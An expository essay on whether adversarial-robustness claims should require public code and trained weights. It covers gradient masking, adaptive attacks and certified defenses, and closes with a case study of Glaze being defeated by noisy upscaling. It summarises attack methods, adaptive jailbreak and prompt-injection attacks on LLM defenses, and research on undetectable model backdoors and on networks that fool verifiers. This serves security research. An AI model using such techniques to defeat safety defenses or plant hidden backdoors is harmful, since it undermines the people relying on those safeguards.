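# Releasing code and trained weights as a requirement for adversarial robustness claims

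## What a robustness claim says and how it is checked

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual example, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labeled the object correctly now mislabels it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces the idea to theoretical work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Research grew rapidly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to generate such inputs against neural networks.

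A defense is any change to the model, or to the software around it, meant to stop these attacks. Papers that propose one normally give a figure for how well the model resists them. Many researchers want the defense's code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behavior) published along with that figure, because they think outsiders cannot check it otherwise. Others keep their defenses private or show them only to testers they choose. The figure means less than it appears to, and whether publication should be required depends a good deal on what it does mean.

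### Threat models and robust accuracy

No model can withstand an attacker who may change anything, because such an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and no classifier should still answer "cat". A robustness claim therefore needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what they know and what they may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

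For images the permitted change is normally a distance. Write x for the original input, x′ for the altered one, and D for some measure of how far apart they are. The attacker may submit any x′ with

D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where ε (epsilon) is the attacker's budget. The most common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, so the condition becomes max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε over all pixel values i. On CIFAR-10, a much-used set of small color photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8/255. Color values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each one up or down by at most 8 steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give a specimen of a complete claim: 90% accuracy, under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031 (about 8/255), against an attacker with full access to the model.

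Real attackers do not keep to such budgets. NIST describes a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Carlini and colleagues concede that the pixel budget matches real threats poorly, but they think a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

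Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right when the attacker may try every change the threat model allows. An image x with correct label y counts only if f(x′) = y for every altered image x′ within the attacker's budget, where f is the classifier. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the term has commonly come to mean accuracy under one standard attack with its steps fixed in advance, which is a different quantity and makes models look more robust.

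### Why the reported figure is an upper bound

Computing robust accuracy exactly is usually infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and with a budget of 8 steps in either direction, each can take up to 17 settings. The number of permitted versions of a single image can therefore be about 3,780 digits long. Some methods avoid checking every version, but they do not scale to large networks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, which means that nobody has an efficient general method for it.

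Researchers test robustness by running attacks. If an attack succeeds, it produces an altered image, and anyone with the model can confirm that the model gets it wrong. A failed attack can mean either that the model is robust on that image or that the attack was too weak to find an adversarial example that exists, as Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) stress in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, set by the strongest attack anyone has tried.

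In a hypothetical example, a team tests its defense on 1,000 images. Its attack leaves 600 of them correctly classified, so the team reports 60% robust accuracy. A year later, somebody else runs a better attack on the same model, within the same budget, and only 150 images are still correctly classified, which lowers the figure to 15%. The model has not changed, so it was never 60% robust, and even 15% is only an upper bound that a third attack might lower. Results from different attacks can also be combined. If the first attack had broken 30 of the 150 images that withstood the second, only 120 would have withstood both, and the right figure would be 12%. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting this way, using the best attack on each image.

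Published figures have fallen in the same way. DiffPure and GDMP are defenses that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean an input before classification. Some earlier tests only approximated the gradients of this long process, partly to save memory. With exact gradients, according to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), DiffPure fell from 70.64% to 55.96% and GDMP from 90.10% to 40.97%. The paper calls the lower figures the actual ones, but *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already brought GDMP down to 24.06% a year earlier. If the two papers used comparable settings, 40.97% was already known to be too high when it was published.

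Certified methods prove that no permitted change to particular images can alter the model's answer, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. The bound is often well below the true value, and the proof covers only those images.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses the model's code and weights. With these the attacker can compute a gradient, which shows, for every pixel, which way to push it to make the model's answer worse. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step many times:

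x′ ← Proj(x′ + α · sign(∇L))

L is the loss, which measures how wrong the answer is. ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and α is the step size. Proj moves the image back inside the budget if a step takes it outside.

A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who receive the model's scores for every possible answer from those who receive only the final answer. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases between black-box and white-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but lacks the weights. Black-box attackers have to work out from repeated queries what white-box attackers can get directly from the gradient. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse.

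An attacker who knows how a model works can use that knowledge to design an adaptive attack, which is one made for the particular defense under test. Standard attacks can fail against some recent defenses that add decoy outputs, called dummy classes, to the classifier. A standard attack counts as a success once any wrong class outscores the right one. A dummy class is the easiest to reach, so the attack ends there without defeating the defense. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that even AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, badly overestimates the robustness of such defenses.

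By 2020, most authors had learned to try adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but this helped less than one might hope. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 defenses they selected from leading conferences, although nearly all had originally been evaluated with some adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues later found the same problem in language models, where robustness is usually measured by the attack's success rate. They attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that draw out content the model should refuse) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material the model processes). The original evaluations reported success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but adaptive attacks achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

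Adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, has held up better than nearly any other defense. But according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly with model size, does not carry over from one threat model to another, and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Gradient masking

According to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), gradient masking is the most common source of wrong robustness claims. Gradient masking is a defect that misleads attacks that follow a model's gradients, so the model looks robust even though adversarial examples still exist.

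Rounding the input can make a gradient-based attack fail even when the classifier is vulnerable. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a defense rounds each one to the nearest tenth before classification. A pixel at 0.53 becomes 0.5, and so does a pixel at 0.531, so the small change doesn't affect the output and the gradient is zero. PGD therefore never moves from its starting point and finds nothing, and the reported robust accuracy is high. But a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets an attacker change the pixel from 0.53 to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so the classifier receives a change of 0.1. Pixels near the middle of a rounding interval can't be pushed across a boundary this way, but if the values are evenly spread, roughly six in ten are close enough.

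Athalye and colleagues got around the problem with a simple method. The attacker runs the defense unchanged, including the rounding, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step had returned its input unaltered. They called the general technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, and used it to defeat a defense that reduced the number of color levels in an image, which is a form of rounding. Seven of nine defenses from a single 2018 conference relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, later found that rounding was responsible for the apparent 90% robustness of one version of a defense called Sabre.

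Masked gradients often leave signs in a paper's results. It is suspicious if a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, since the white-box attacker has strictly more to work with. It is also suspicious if a many-step attack does worse than a one-step attack, or if the success rate stays flat as the budget grows. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image solid gray, so accuracy better than guessing at that budget means the test is broken. Readers can apply these checks to a published table without access to the model, but the checks miss some cases. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear signs of a problem in the evaluation of one method for detecting adversarial examples, but their final attack reduced the method's detection rate to 0%.

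### What there is to check

Many of these failures come down to details that a conference paper has little room for. In practice the reported figure depends on:

- the preprocessing, which is whatever happens to an input before it reaches the network, such as rounding, cropping or denoising
- the architecture, including any unusual layers
- the trained weights, which authors save in files called checkpoints, each a record of the weights at one point in training
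- the inference settings, for example how many random samples the model averages over, or the threshold at which a detector rejects an input
- the evaluation script, which fixes the attack, its loss function, its step size and its number of steps

These items and the data make up a paper's artifacts. A setting that looks minor can decide the outcome. One defense that Tramèr and colleagues examined drew ten random samples per class by default. It misclassified the same unmodified image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting that image repeatedly. Drawing more samples would have fixed this without changing the weights, but the defense would have run more slowly. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to include a one-line script that runs the complete defense on a given input, because developers tend to care more about running their own evaluation quickly.

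### Rerun, rebuild and re-attack

Rerunning a result means running the paper's own code on its own model to check the reported number. This can catch a mistyped table, a missing component or a number from another version of the model, but not a weak attack, because the rerun uses the same attack.

Zimmermann and colleagues examined a defense with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. They modified its network so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example, then ran the original evaluation's attack on it. The attack found one only 4% of the time, which led them to a mistake in the evaluation code. The network contained batch-normalization layers, which rescale signals using statistics that should stay fixed after training. The code had left these layers unfrozen, so the model behaved differently while under attack. When Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layers and raised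 the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. Rerunning the original code unchanged would have repeated the mistake and seemed to confirm the claim. Eleven of the thirteen published evaluations they checked with modified networks failed the test.

The mistake can also come from the attack library. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that the PGD code in the four most popular libraries at the time returned the last image on the attack's path, even when an earlier image had already fooled the model. Two laboratories using the same library could therefore have agreed perfectly while both overstated the model's robustness.

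Rebuilding a defense means writing or training it again, from the paper's description or its training code. This produces a new model with different weights, so if it does badly, the original authors can reply that the rebuild went wrong. A good result does not prove the defense robust either. Athalye and colleagues re-implemented thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. They reproduced the original figure of 80% with the original attack, but got 30% with their own.

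Re-attacking means testing the authors' own model with an attack they did not try. Tramèr and colleagues did this to k-Winners-Take-All, a defense whose layers keep only their largest values and set the rest to zero, which deliberately disrupts the gradients. The paper had claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for the adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues took the authors' released model, averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, and reduced that accuracy to 0.16%. Anyone with the same weights can run the altered images through the model and check the answers, so a successful re-attack is hard to dispute. A failed one is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how hard the attacker tried and how much of the defense the attacker had access to.

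## The case for requiring both code and trained weights

The fullest statement of this position is in the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, a group from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen. Several of them had spent the previous years breaking other people's defenses. They argue that even the most careful evaluation can have subtle but fundamental flaws, and that releasing the full source code and trained model is one of the most useful ways to ensure its "eventual correctness". They expect outsiders to find mistakes that the original tests missed, and they want those outsiders to have the code and model they need to do so.

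They argue that publishing the code makes other people much more likely to analyze the defense. The code also supplies details that an eight-page conference paper leaves out, so they treat it as the definitive description of the algorithm. They consider the weights equally important, especially when training costs more than some researchers can afford. The released model should be the one that produced the paper's results, as far as the software allows. A different model is much less useful because its results may not be comparable with the paper's.

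Athalye and colleagues had made a similar recommendation a year earlier, when only four of the nine defenses they studied had complete code available. They thought releasing code and a trained model was perhaps the most useful way to make a claim testable. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) calls it crucial to release code, trained models and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) so that reviewers can reproduce the original evaluation. That aim is narrower than letting others attack the model again, which is the main reason to release weights.

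### The argument step by step

None of these works sets the reasoning out formally. Reconstructed, it runs roughly like this:

1. A robustness claim covers every attack that the threat model allows.
2. Testing such a claim takes attacks fitted to the exact model.
3. The paper alone does not fix what that model is.
4. If outsiders break a rebuilt version, the authors can dismiss the result as a break of something else.
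5. So outsiders need the original code and weights.

Authors can avoid the requirement by claiming less. If a paper claims only that its model reaches 60% accuracy under 20-step PGD, its table of results supports the claim. But such a claim is of little use to anyone who faces a real adversary, who can choose a different attack. It is also easy to make. Carlini and colleagues point out that many defenses almost perfectly stop the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that was never meant as a strong test. They call robustness a "negative goal" because authors have to show that no attack works. Random testing is poor evidence of that. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while an attacker only has to find one such input.

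The work of Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 suggests that the test needs attacks fitted to the exact model, even though standard attacks run on almost any classifier and a public query service might seem to be enough for the black-box ones. No single strategy would have beaten all 13 defenses they studied, and they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. For each defense, they read the paper and the code, guessed at a weakness, built an attack around the guess and revised it after seeing how it failed. AI agents can now do much of this programming, but they still need a model to attack.

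A better version of the objection is that outsiders can design an attack without the original weights. The design depends mainly on how the defense works, which the code shows, although the exact pixel changes depend on the weights. Outsiders could develop an attack on a copy they had trained themselves, then send it to the authors to run on the original. This would sometimes work. But if the attack failed, the outsiders couldn't look inside the original model, and the authors, who have the most to lose from a successful attack, would be the ones running it.

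A more complete paper could in principle specify the model exactly, since appendices can be long and training code with a fixed random seed would determine the weights. Athalye and colleagues treat a complete specification, including every hyperparameter, as necessary for a testable claim, and release as the best way to provide it. This step of the argument is therefore a practical observation about papers, and a small model with a full recipe might be an exception. For most defenses, a recipe is a weaker substitute for the weights than it looks, because training takes a lot of compute and a second run can turn out less robust than the first. The reported figure also comes from the program, even where the paper's text describes something different.

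The most doubtful claim is that authors can dismiss a break of a rebuilt version of their defense. Most defense papers propose a method, and the checkpoint is only an example of it. If outsiders follow the method faithfully and the result breaks, it seems fair to call the method broken. Authors also concede more readily than this claim suggests. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all 13 defenses and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

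However, the code for all 13 was public or available on request, so these concessions reveal little about what happens when attackers have to improvise. Athalye and colleagues had to improvise with PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model called PixelCNN. They used a related model, PixelCNN++, because a trained version was available, and accuracy fell to 9%, against the 46% originally claimed. The substitution may have made no difference, but only an attack on the original could settle that. Guo and colleagues, whose defense rebuilds images from patches of clean ones, told Athalye and colleagues that it might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know the exact patching process. Attacking a defense with its original code and weights leaves its authors fewer such differences to point to.

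Even if every step holds, the conclusion is slightly too strong. The steps show that somebody independent must be able to attack the original, but a company could arrange that without publication by lending its model to a few outside testers. The case for publication is then that nobody knows in advance who will find the flaw, and that the company would be choosing its own testers. Testing also takes longer without the original code and weights. According to Carlini and colleagues, re-implementing the defenses in the 2018 study took five times as long as evaluating their security. With working code and weights, the same people could have examined up to six times as many defenses in the same time.

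### Why release is not a guarantee

Releasing code and weights does not ensure that a flaw will be found. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest developer who hides a backdoor in a classifier. Anyone with the secret backdoor key can slightly change any input to get whatever answer they want. If the developer can undetectably backdoor a training method that produces robust classifiers, the resulting classifier has an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one.

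How well a developer can hide a backdoor depends on what the tester can see. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to use digital signatures to backdoor any model against a tester who can only submit queries. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. They proved undetectability against a tester with the weights and the training data only for particular methods, including random Fourier features, which trains a simple model on top of randomly chosen wave functions, and a type of network with one hidden layer. Both proofs rest on unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) has since implemented the Fourier construction.

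These results suggest that releasing code and weights helps testers, though it may not be sufficient. Proofs that detection is impossible cover every kind of model when testers can only make queries, but only a few kinds when testers have the weights. The results also concern deliberate fraud, whereas most of the broken defenses in the literature look like honest mistakes, which are much easier to find.

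### Kerckhoffs' principle

Carlini and colleagues also appeal to a rule from cryptography, though they do so to discuss threat models, not to recommend release. Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883, which Petitcolas (2023) gives in English in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. The second is that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. The modern form of the principle, which Claude Shannon later put as "the enemy knows the system", is that security should depend only on the key and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

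A defense paper's threat model should assume an attacker who knows how the defense works. Carlini and colleagues think it unreasonable to rely on a secret algorithm, even in a black-box setting. Athalye and colleagues say the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model, though the weights may stay secret.

None of this obliges anyone to publish anything. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, points out that under the principle, security must not depend on a secret design, but whether to reveal the design is a separate decision. In a 1975 computer security paper excerpted in Levchenko (2017), *Principles*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended open designs, partly so that skeptical users could convince themselves that a system was adequate. But they noted that some people, especially those used to military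 security, accepted the principle and still wanted the design kept secret, to make attacks harder and more likely to be detected. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, agree that hiding a good design can make it harder to attack, but think it is a mistake to rely on the hiding.

Schneier instead bases the argument for publication on peer review. He could not think of any cryptographic system developed in secret that turned out to be free of flaws once the public saw it. He considers publication worthwhile when many people are able and willing to examine the system, and when others on the same side build such systems and can learn from the mistakes. Academic research on adversarial defenses meets both conditions reasonably well. Schneier's counterexample is missile guidance, where publication would help enemies but few people on the same side. Some deployed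 defenses may be closer to that case, such as Glaze, a closed tool that alters artists' images to hinder AI imitation.

Claims of white-box robustness assume that attackers already have the weights, so publishing them gives attackers nothing beyond that assumption. Researchers who make such a claim contradict themselves if they withhold the weights for security reasons, although they may have other reasons, such as private training data.

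### Can the weights be the key?

Kerckhoffs' principle allows a secret key, so a developer might publish the design and call the weights the key. Carlini and colleagues consider a secret legitimate only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract any information about it by querying the system. Randomness generated afresh for each query meets both conditions.

Replacing a model's weights requires a training run, whereas a new password takes seconds to make. Replacing the weights also may not help much, because adversarial examples often transfer: an image altered to fool one model will often fool another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. A new cryptographic key makes the stolen one useless for new messages, but an attacker who has stolen a model's old weights can still use them to make adversarial examples, some of which will probably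 work on the new model.

Trained weights are also hard to protect from extraction, because every answer the model gives depends on them and so reveals something about them. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple case in which a defense adds one fixed secret vector to the network's output. An attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Recovering millions of weights is far harder, but the attacker doesn't need their exact values, since repeated queries can yield a usable estimate of the gradient. By Schneier's rule, anything that must stay secret for a system to be secure is part of its key, so a defense that fails once its weights leak is in practice relying on a poor key.

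Some researchers have built defenses with a proper key. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) assume that the attacker knows the algorithm but not a secret key, and they do not address the white-box case. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector for unusual activity inside the network. The key determines which activity is forbidden, and the defender can change the key after an attack. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a key to scramble each image before classification. Replacing that key means retraining the model, which is also a weakness of using the weights as the key. Its threat model also assumes that the attacker cannot see the model's outputs under the correct key, whereas Athalye and colleagues consider query access the minimum.

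Keyed defenses need only a small change to the release rule. Authors can publish the code and a model trained with a throwaway key for outsiders to attack. A defense that keeps its weights secret, and claims robustness only against attackers who lack them, is a harder case. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the stated threat model, so an attack that used the weights would not refute the claim. To test such a defense, outsiders strictly need only the training recipe and generous query access. The argument for releasing weights therefore applies in full only to white-box claims, which all 13 defenses in the 2020 study made.

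### No credence, or less credence

Under the strong version of the requirement, a robustness claim deserves no credence unless its code and trained weights are released, while under the weak version it deserves less credence than it would if both were released.

Carlini and colleagues seem on balance to hold the weak thesis, though they can be quoted in support of the strong one too. Their checklist puts release among the items whose neglect probably means "fundamental and irredeemable flaws". But they also describe the checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation, suggest that authors who depart from it explain why, and admit that some of the strongest known defenses miss some items. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, does not enforce the strong thesis. Its checklist, reproduced in *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024), encourages release but tells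 reviewers not to reject a paper just for lacking code, unless code is central to the contribution.

A little arithmetic shows what release adds. Let p be the probability, on the day of publication, that a claim is roughly true. Let b be the chance that somebody breaks a false claim within two years. If nobody has broken it by then, and true claims never break, the probability that it is true is

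p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − b))

Suppose the initial probability that a robustness claim is true is p = 0.2, close to the two defenses in nine whose claims Athalye and colleagues could not reduce. Suppose also, with values invented for illustration, that the chance of a false claim being publicly broken within two years is b = 0.8 if code and weights are released and b = 0.3 if they are not. If nobody has published a break after two years, the probability that the claim is true rises to about 56% with release, but only to about 26% without it. At publication the two claims are equally credible, unless the willingness to release is itself a good sign. Release mainly makes the later absence of a break more informative, and only if people try to break the defense. Hall and colleagues cite a similar warning from Schneier that open-source software is safer only if somebody studies the code.

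On this account the strong thesis is wrong as a general rule, because it would require p to be zero, and some claims are believable from the start. The standard adversarially trained model that Athalye and colleagues examined kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and their attacks did not undermine the claims made for it. A new paper that reports about 47% from the same method needs little proof. But if a paper reports 90% from a new mechanism and releases nothing, a reader who followed the strong thesis would be nearly right.

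### Defenses with a mathematical guarantee

Certified defenses are a good test of the argument, because no future attack can overturn a correct proof. Outsiders don't need to design attacks for the model, so that step drops out. But they still need to know which model the proof is about. A common certification method, CROWN, works through the network layer by layer and traps the values z of each layer between two linear functions of the input:

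A₁x + d₁ ≤ z ≤ A₂x + d₂ for every x within ε of the original image

CROWN computes the matrices A₁ and A₂ and the vectors d₁ and d₂ from the weights. If the final bounds show that no wrong class can outscore the predicted one, the image is certified. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may be too loose. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the bounds, so a certificate for one checkpoint doesn't apply to another.

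Checking a robustness certificate usually requires the trained weights. *TorchLean* (2026), a system built on the proof-checking language Lean, lets an outside solver produce the bounds and then checks them with a small trusted program. Readers don't have to trust the solver, but the checker still needs the network's weights.

In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that need as well. Their system, PANDA, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that convince someone a statement is true without revealing why. The model's owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, which reveals nothing about them but prevents the owner from switching to different ones later. The owner then runs CROWN in private and proves that each step was correct for the committed weights. On networks with 2.9 million parameters that classify handwritten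 digits, a proof took about four to six minutes to produce and 10 to 14 seconds to check.

This is a counterexample to the strong thesis, since a reader could have good grounds to believe a certified claim without seeing the weights. But each proof covers a single image and takes 226 seconds, so proofs for 10,000 images would take one processor core about 26 days, compared with a little over an hour for CROWN alone. The owner must also disclose the architecture, though padding could disguise its exact size. The proof applies to a version of the calculation with rounded numbers, and only experimental evidence links that version to the ordinary model. For simplicity, the implementation that Zhong and colleagues timed used variants of the protocols that lack the zero-knowledge property, though they expect the private variants to be only modestly slower.

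Certificates can also fail because of how computers do arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warns that verifiers typically assume exact real arithmetic, while hardware rounds at every step, and that the difference can invalidate a guarantee. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit features of the environment they run in, such as the order and precision of the arithmetic. These networks misled every verifier tested. A certificate therefore covers a network together with the software and hardware that run it, so the code and inference settings matter almost as much as they do for an uncertified defense.

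Most defenses have no certificate to check. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues observed that the best uncertified defenses often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude better than anything provable. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle also help with uncertified defenses, by showing that a committed model scored 60% under a named attack. But that would only amount to rerunning the attack privately, so if the attack was too weak, the proof would confirm a score that was too high.

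## The case for keeping a defense closed

Nobody relies on most published defenses for protection, so if somebody breaks one, its developers lose a result and other researchers learn something. A deployed defense has users, and its developers may reasonably care more about them than about making their claim easy to test.

Supporters of closed defenses argue that people are being harmed now and that even a leaky defense reduces the harm. Nobody knows how to build a perfect one, so waiting for it leaves people unprotected. In their view, an attacker who has the code can see exactly what the defense does and practice on a private copy indefinitely. Attackers without the code have to work out what the defense does first. Some will manage it, but many won't bother, because they lack the skill or stand to gain too little. Publication therefore helps attackers and harms users, while most of its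 benefits go to other researchers. They see no conflict with Kerckhoffs' principle, which only warns against relying on a secret design.

The benefit of keeping a defense closed depends largely on how quickly a successful attack spreads. If the first person to break the defense releases an easy-to-use tool, secrecy no longer hinders the unskilled attackers it was supposed to deter.

### What Glaze does and what its makers claim

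Glaze, a program from the University of Chicago, is a prominent defense that its makers deliberately keep closed. It is meant to stop people from using image generators to imitate a living artist's style. People usually do this by fine-tuning a generator such as Stable Diffusion, or training it a little further, on the artist's pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that as few as 20 pictures can be enough, and that the training takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

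Artists run Glaze on a picture before they post it. A generator's feature extractor, Φ, turns each training picture x into a list of numbers that captures its content and style. Glaze makes a second version of the picture, x_T, in some quite different style, and then searches for a small change δ such that

Φ(x + δ) ≈ Φ(x_T)

while keeping the visible change within a fixed budget. To a person, a realistic charcoal portrait still looks like one. A generator that trains on it learns something closer to, say, abstract painting, and then produces the wrong style when a user asks for that artist's.

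Glaze reverses the roles in an ordinary robustness claim. The artist alters the input, the forger owns the model, and Shan and colleagues claim that the forger cannot undo the alteration well enough to copy the style. The forger may change a downloaded picture in any way, with no pixel budget. There is no correct label to check against, so people have to judge the results. The team showed artists imitations next to the originals and counted how many rated the protection successful. With Stable Diffusion, over 93% did under normal conditions, compared with under 5% when the pictures had no protection. The figure stayed above 85% when the team tried to defeat Glaze with noise, compression, upscaling and a more robust feature extractor.

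In those last tests, Shan and colleagues assumed that the forger knew the algorithm and the feature extractor. Their published claim therefore does not depend on secrecy, and keeping the code closed is an extra precaution. According to the Glaze website, the program is free, but its makers keep the source code closed to make adaptive attacks harder. The site also warns that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and that future methods might expose art it once protected. Artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times by June 2023, three months after its release.

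Even so, Glaze is only partly closed. Anyone can download the program, run it on as many pictures as they like and compare the results with the originals. It works offline and sends no pictures back to its makers, which protects artists' privacy but means the makers can't see who is probing it.

### An outside test

Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr had broken many earlier defenses.

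Hönig and colleagues used the developers' own code for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Glaze had no public code and its developers were unable to share any, so they ran version 1.1.1 of the Windows program as a black box. The Glaze team gave them the script it had used to fine-tune the generator in its own evaluation. This was useful because Glaze worked much less well with a standard script from Hugging Face, a widely used source of models and machine-learning code, even before anyone tried to remove the protection. The two scripts differed mainly in the software library, the model and the settings, none of which an artist can control.

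Hönig and colleagues then tried four ways of cleaning the pictures before training on them. Three of these used off-the-shelf tools:

- adding a little random noise
- having an image generator redraw the picture, which is the DiffPure method used as an attack
- adding noise and then running an AI upscaler, which they called noisy upscaling

The remaining method was more elaborate and needed access to the generator's internals, but it brought no significant advantage.

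To measure success, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They generated images for ten prompts per artist, once with a model trained on protected pictures and once with a model trained on unprotected ones. Five paid online annotators compared each pair, judging quality and style in separate studies. The success rate is the share of judgments that favored the image made from protected art. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it spoiled nearly every imitation.

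Forgers' success rate was already 30% without trying to remove Glaze. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original evaluation implied at most 10% on this measure. With noisy upscaling, the median artist's rate rose to 40%. A forger who tried all four methods and kept the best result for each picture would have matched imitations of unprotected art for most of the artists, though this comparison gives the forger four attempts and the baseline only one.

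At 40%, annotators still preferred the imitation of unprotected art 60% of the time, which suggests that Glaze had some effect. But a forger doesn't need to win that comparison, only to produce something good enough to pass. The study covered only ten artists, and protection varied a lot between them. The annotators were not artists, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that exposed the tools' limits. Artists might well be harder to fool. Hönig and colleagues answer that ordinary people buy art too, so their judgment affects an artist's income.

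The result counts against the argument for secrecy because the attackers needed neither Glaze's code nor much expertise. Their most successful methods relied on techniques that predate Glaze. Secrecy makes it harder to design an attack around a particular defense, but it doesn't protect against a generic method that happens to work.

### The Glaze team's reply

Hönig and colleagues told the Glaze team about their results before publication. The team thanked them for the rigorous testing and confirmed part of their findings in its own tests, where noisy upscaling had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. Hönig and colleagues had gone further and called version 2.0 ineffective against their methods. The team then released version 2.1, which it had adjusted to resist noisy upscaling.

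The team also pointed out a drawback for the forger, which is that noisy upscaling replaces much of the picture with the upscaler's estimates and so discards details of the style along with the protection. It found the damage worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast work, while smooth pictures with flat colors were easier to clean. This seems plausible and fits the large differences between artists in the outside test.

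The team's main disagreement was about whether imperfect protection is worth having. It compared Glaze to antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are valuable even though none is guaranteed to stop future attacks. The team argued that artists suffer harm every day and that most of them understand that protecting their work is a continuing struggle. When an attack appears, the team will improve Glaze and artists will reapply it to their pictures.

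The comparison with spam filters holds up to a point. An updated filter protects its user from new spam, and old spam no longer matters much, but a forger who downloaded a picture last year still has it with last year's protection. Hönig and colleagues point out that version 2.1 cannot help art that is already online in an older form. Artists can replace the copies on their own websites, but not the ones in archives or on other people's computers.

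Hönig and colleagues wrote that an insecure tool can leave artists worse off if it persuades them to post work they would otherwise have held back. The Glaze team took this as a broader claim, that imperfect protection is worse than none. Whether the tool does harm in this way depends on what artists would do without it. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, over 95% of the artists posted their work online, and 53% of those had cut back or expected to because of AI imitation. A tool that stops some forgers is a gain for artists who would post anyway, even though it slightly alters their pictures, but a broken tool could be worse than nothing for those who post only because of Glaze. Both groups are probably large, so neither side can settle the matter by appealing to artists in general.

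The Glaze team first tested the attack with its own reconstruction. After Hönig and colleagues sent their code, the team added new results and acknowledged in its reply that the original attack produced better images than the reconstruction had. The team was competent and had every reason to get the attack right, yet it had built a weaker version that made Glaze look stronger than it was. It could correct this because the attackers shared their code, although the team had been unable to share its own code with them.

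### Do researchers assume attackers who know too much?

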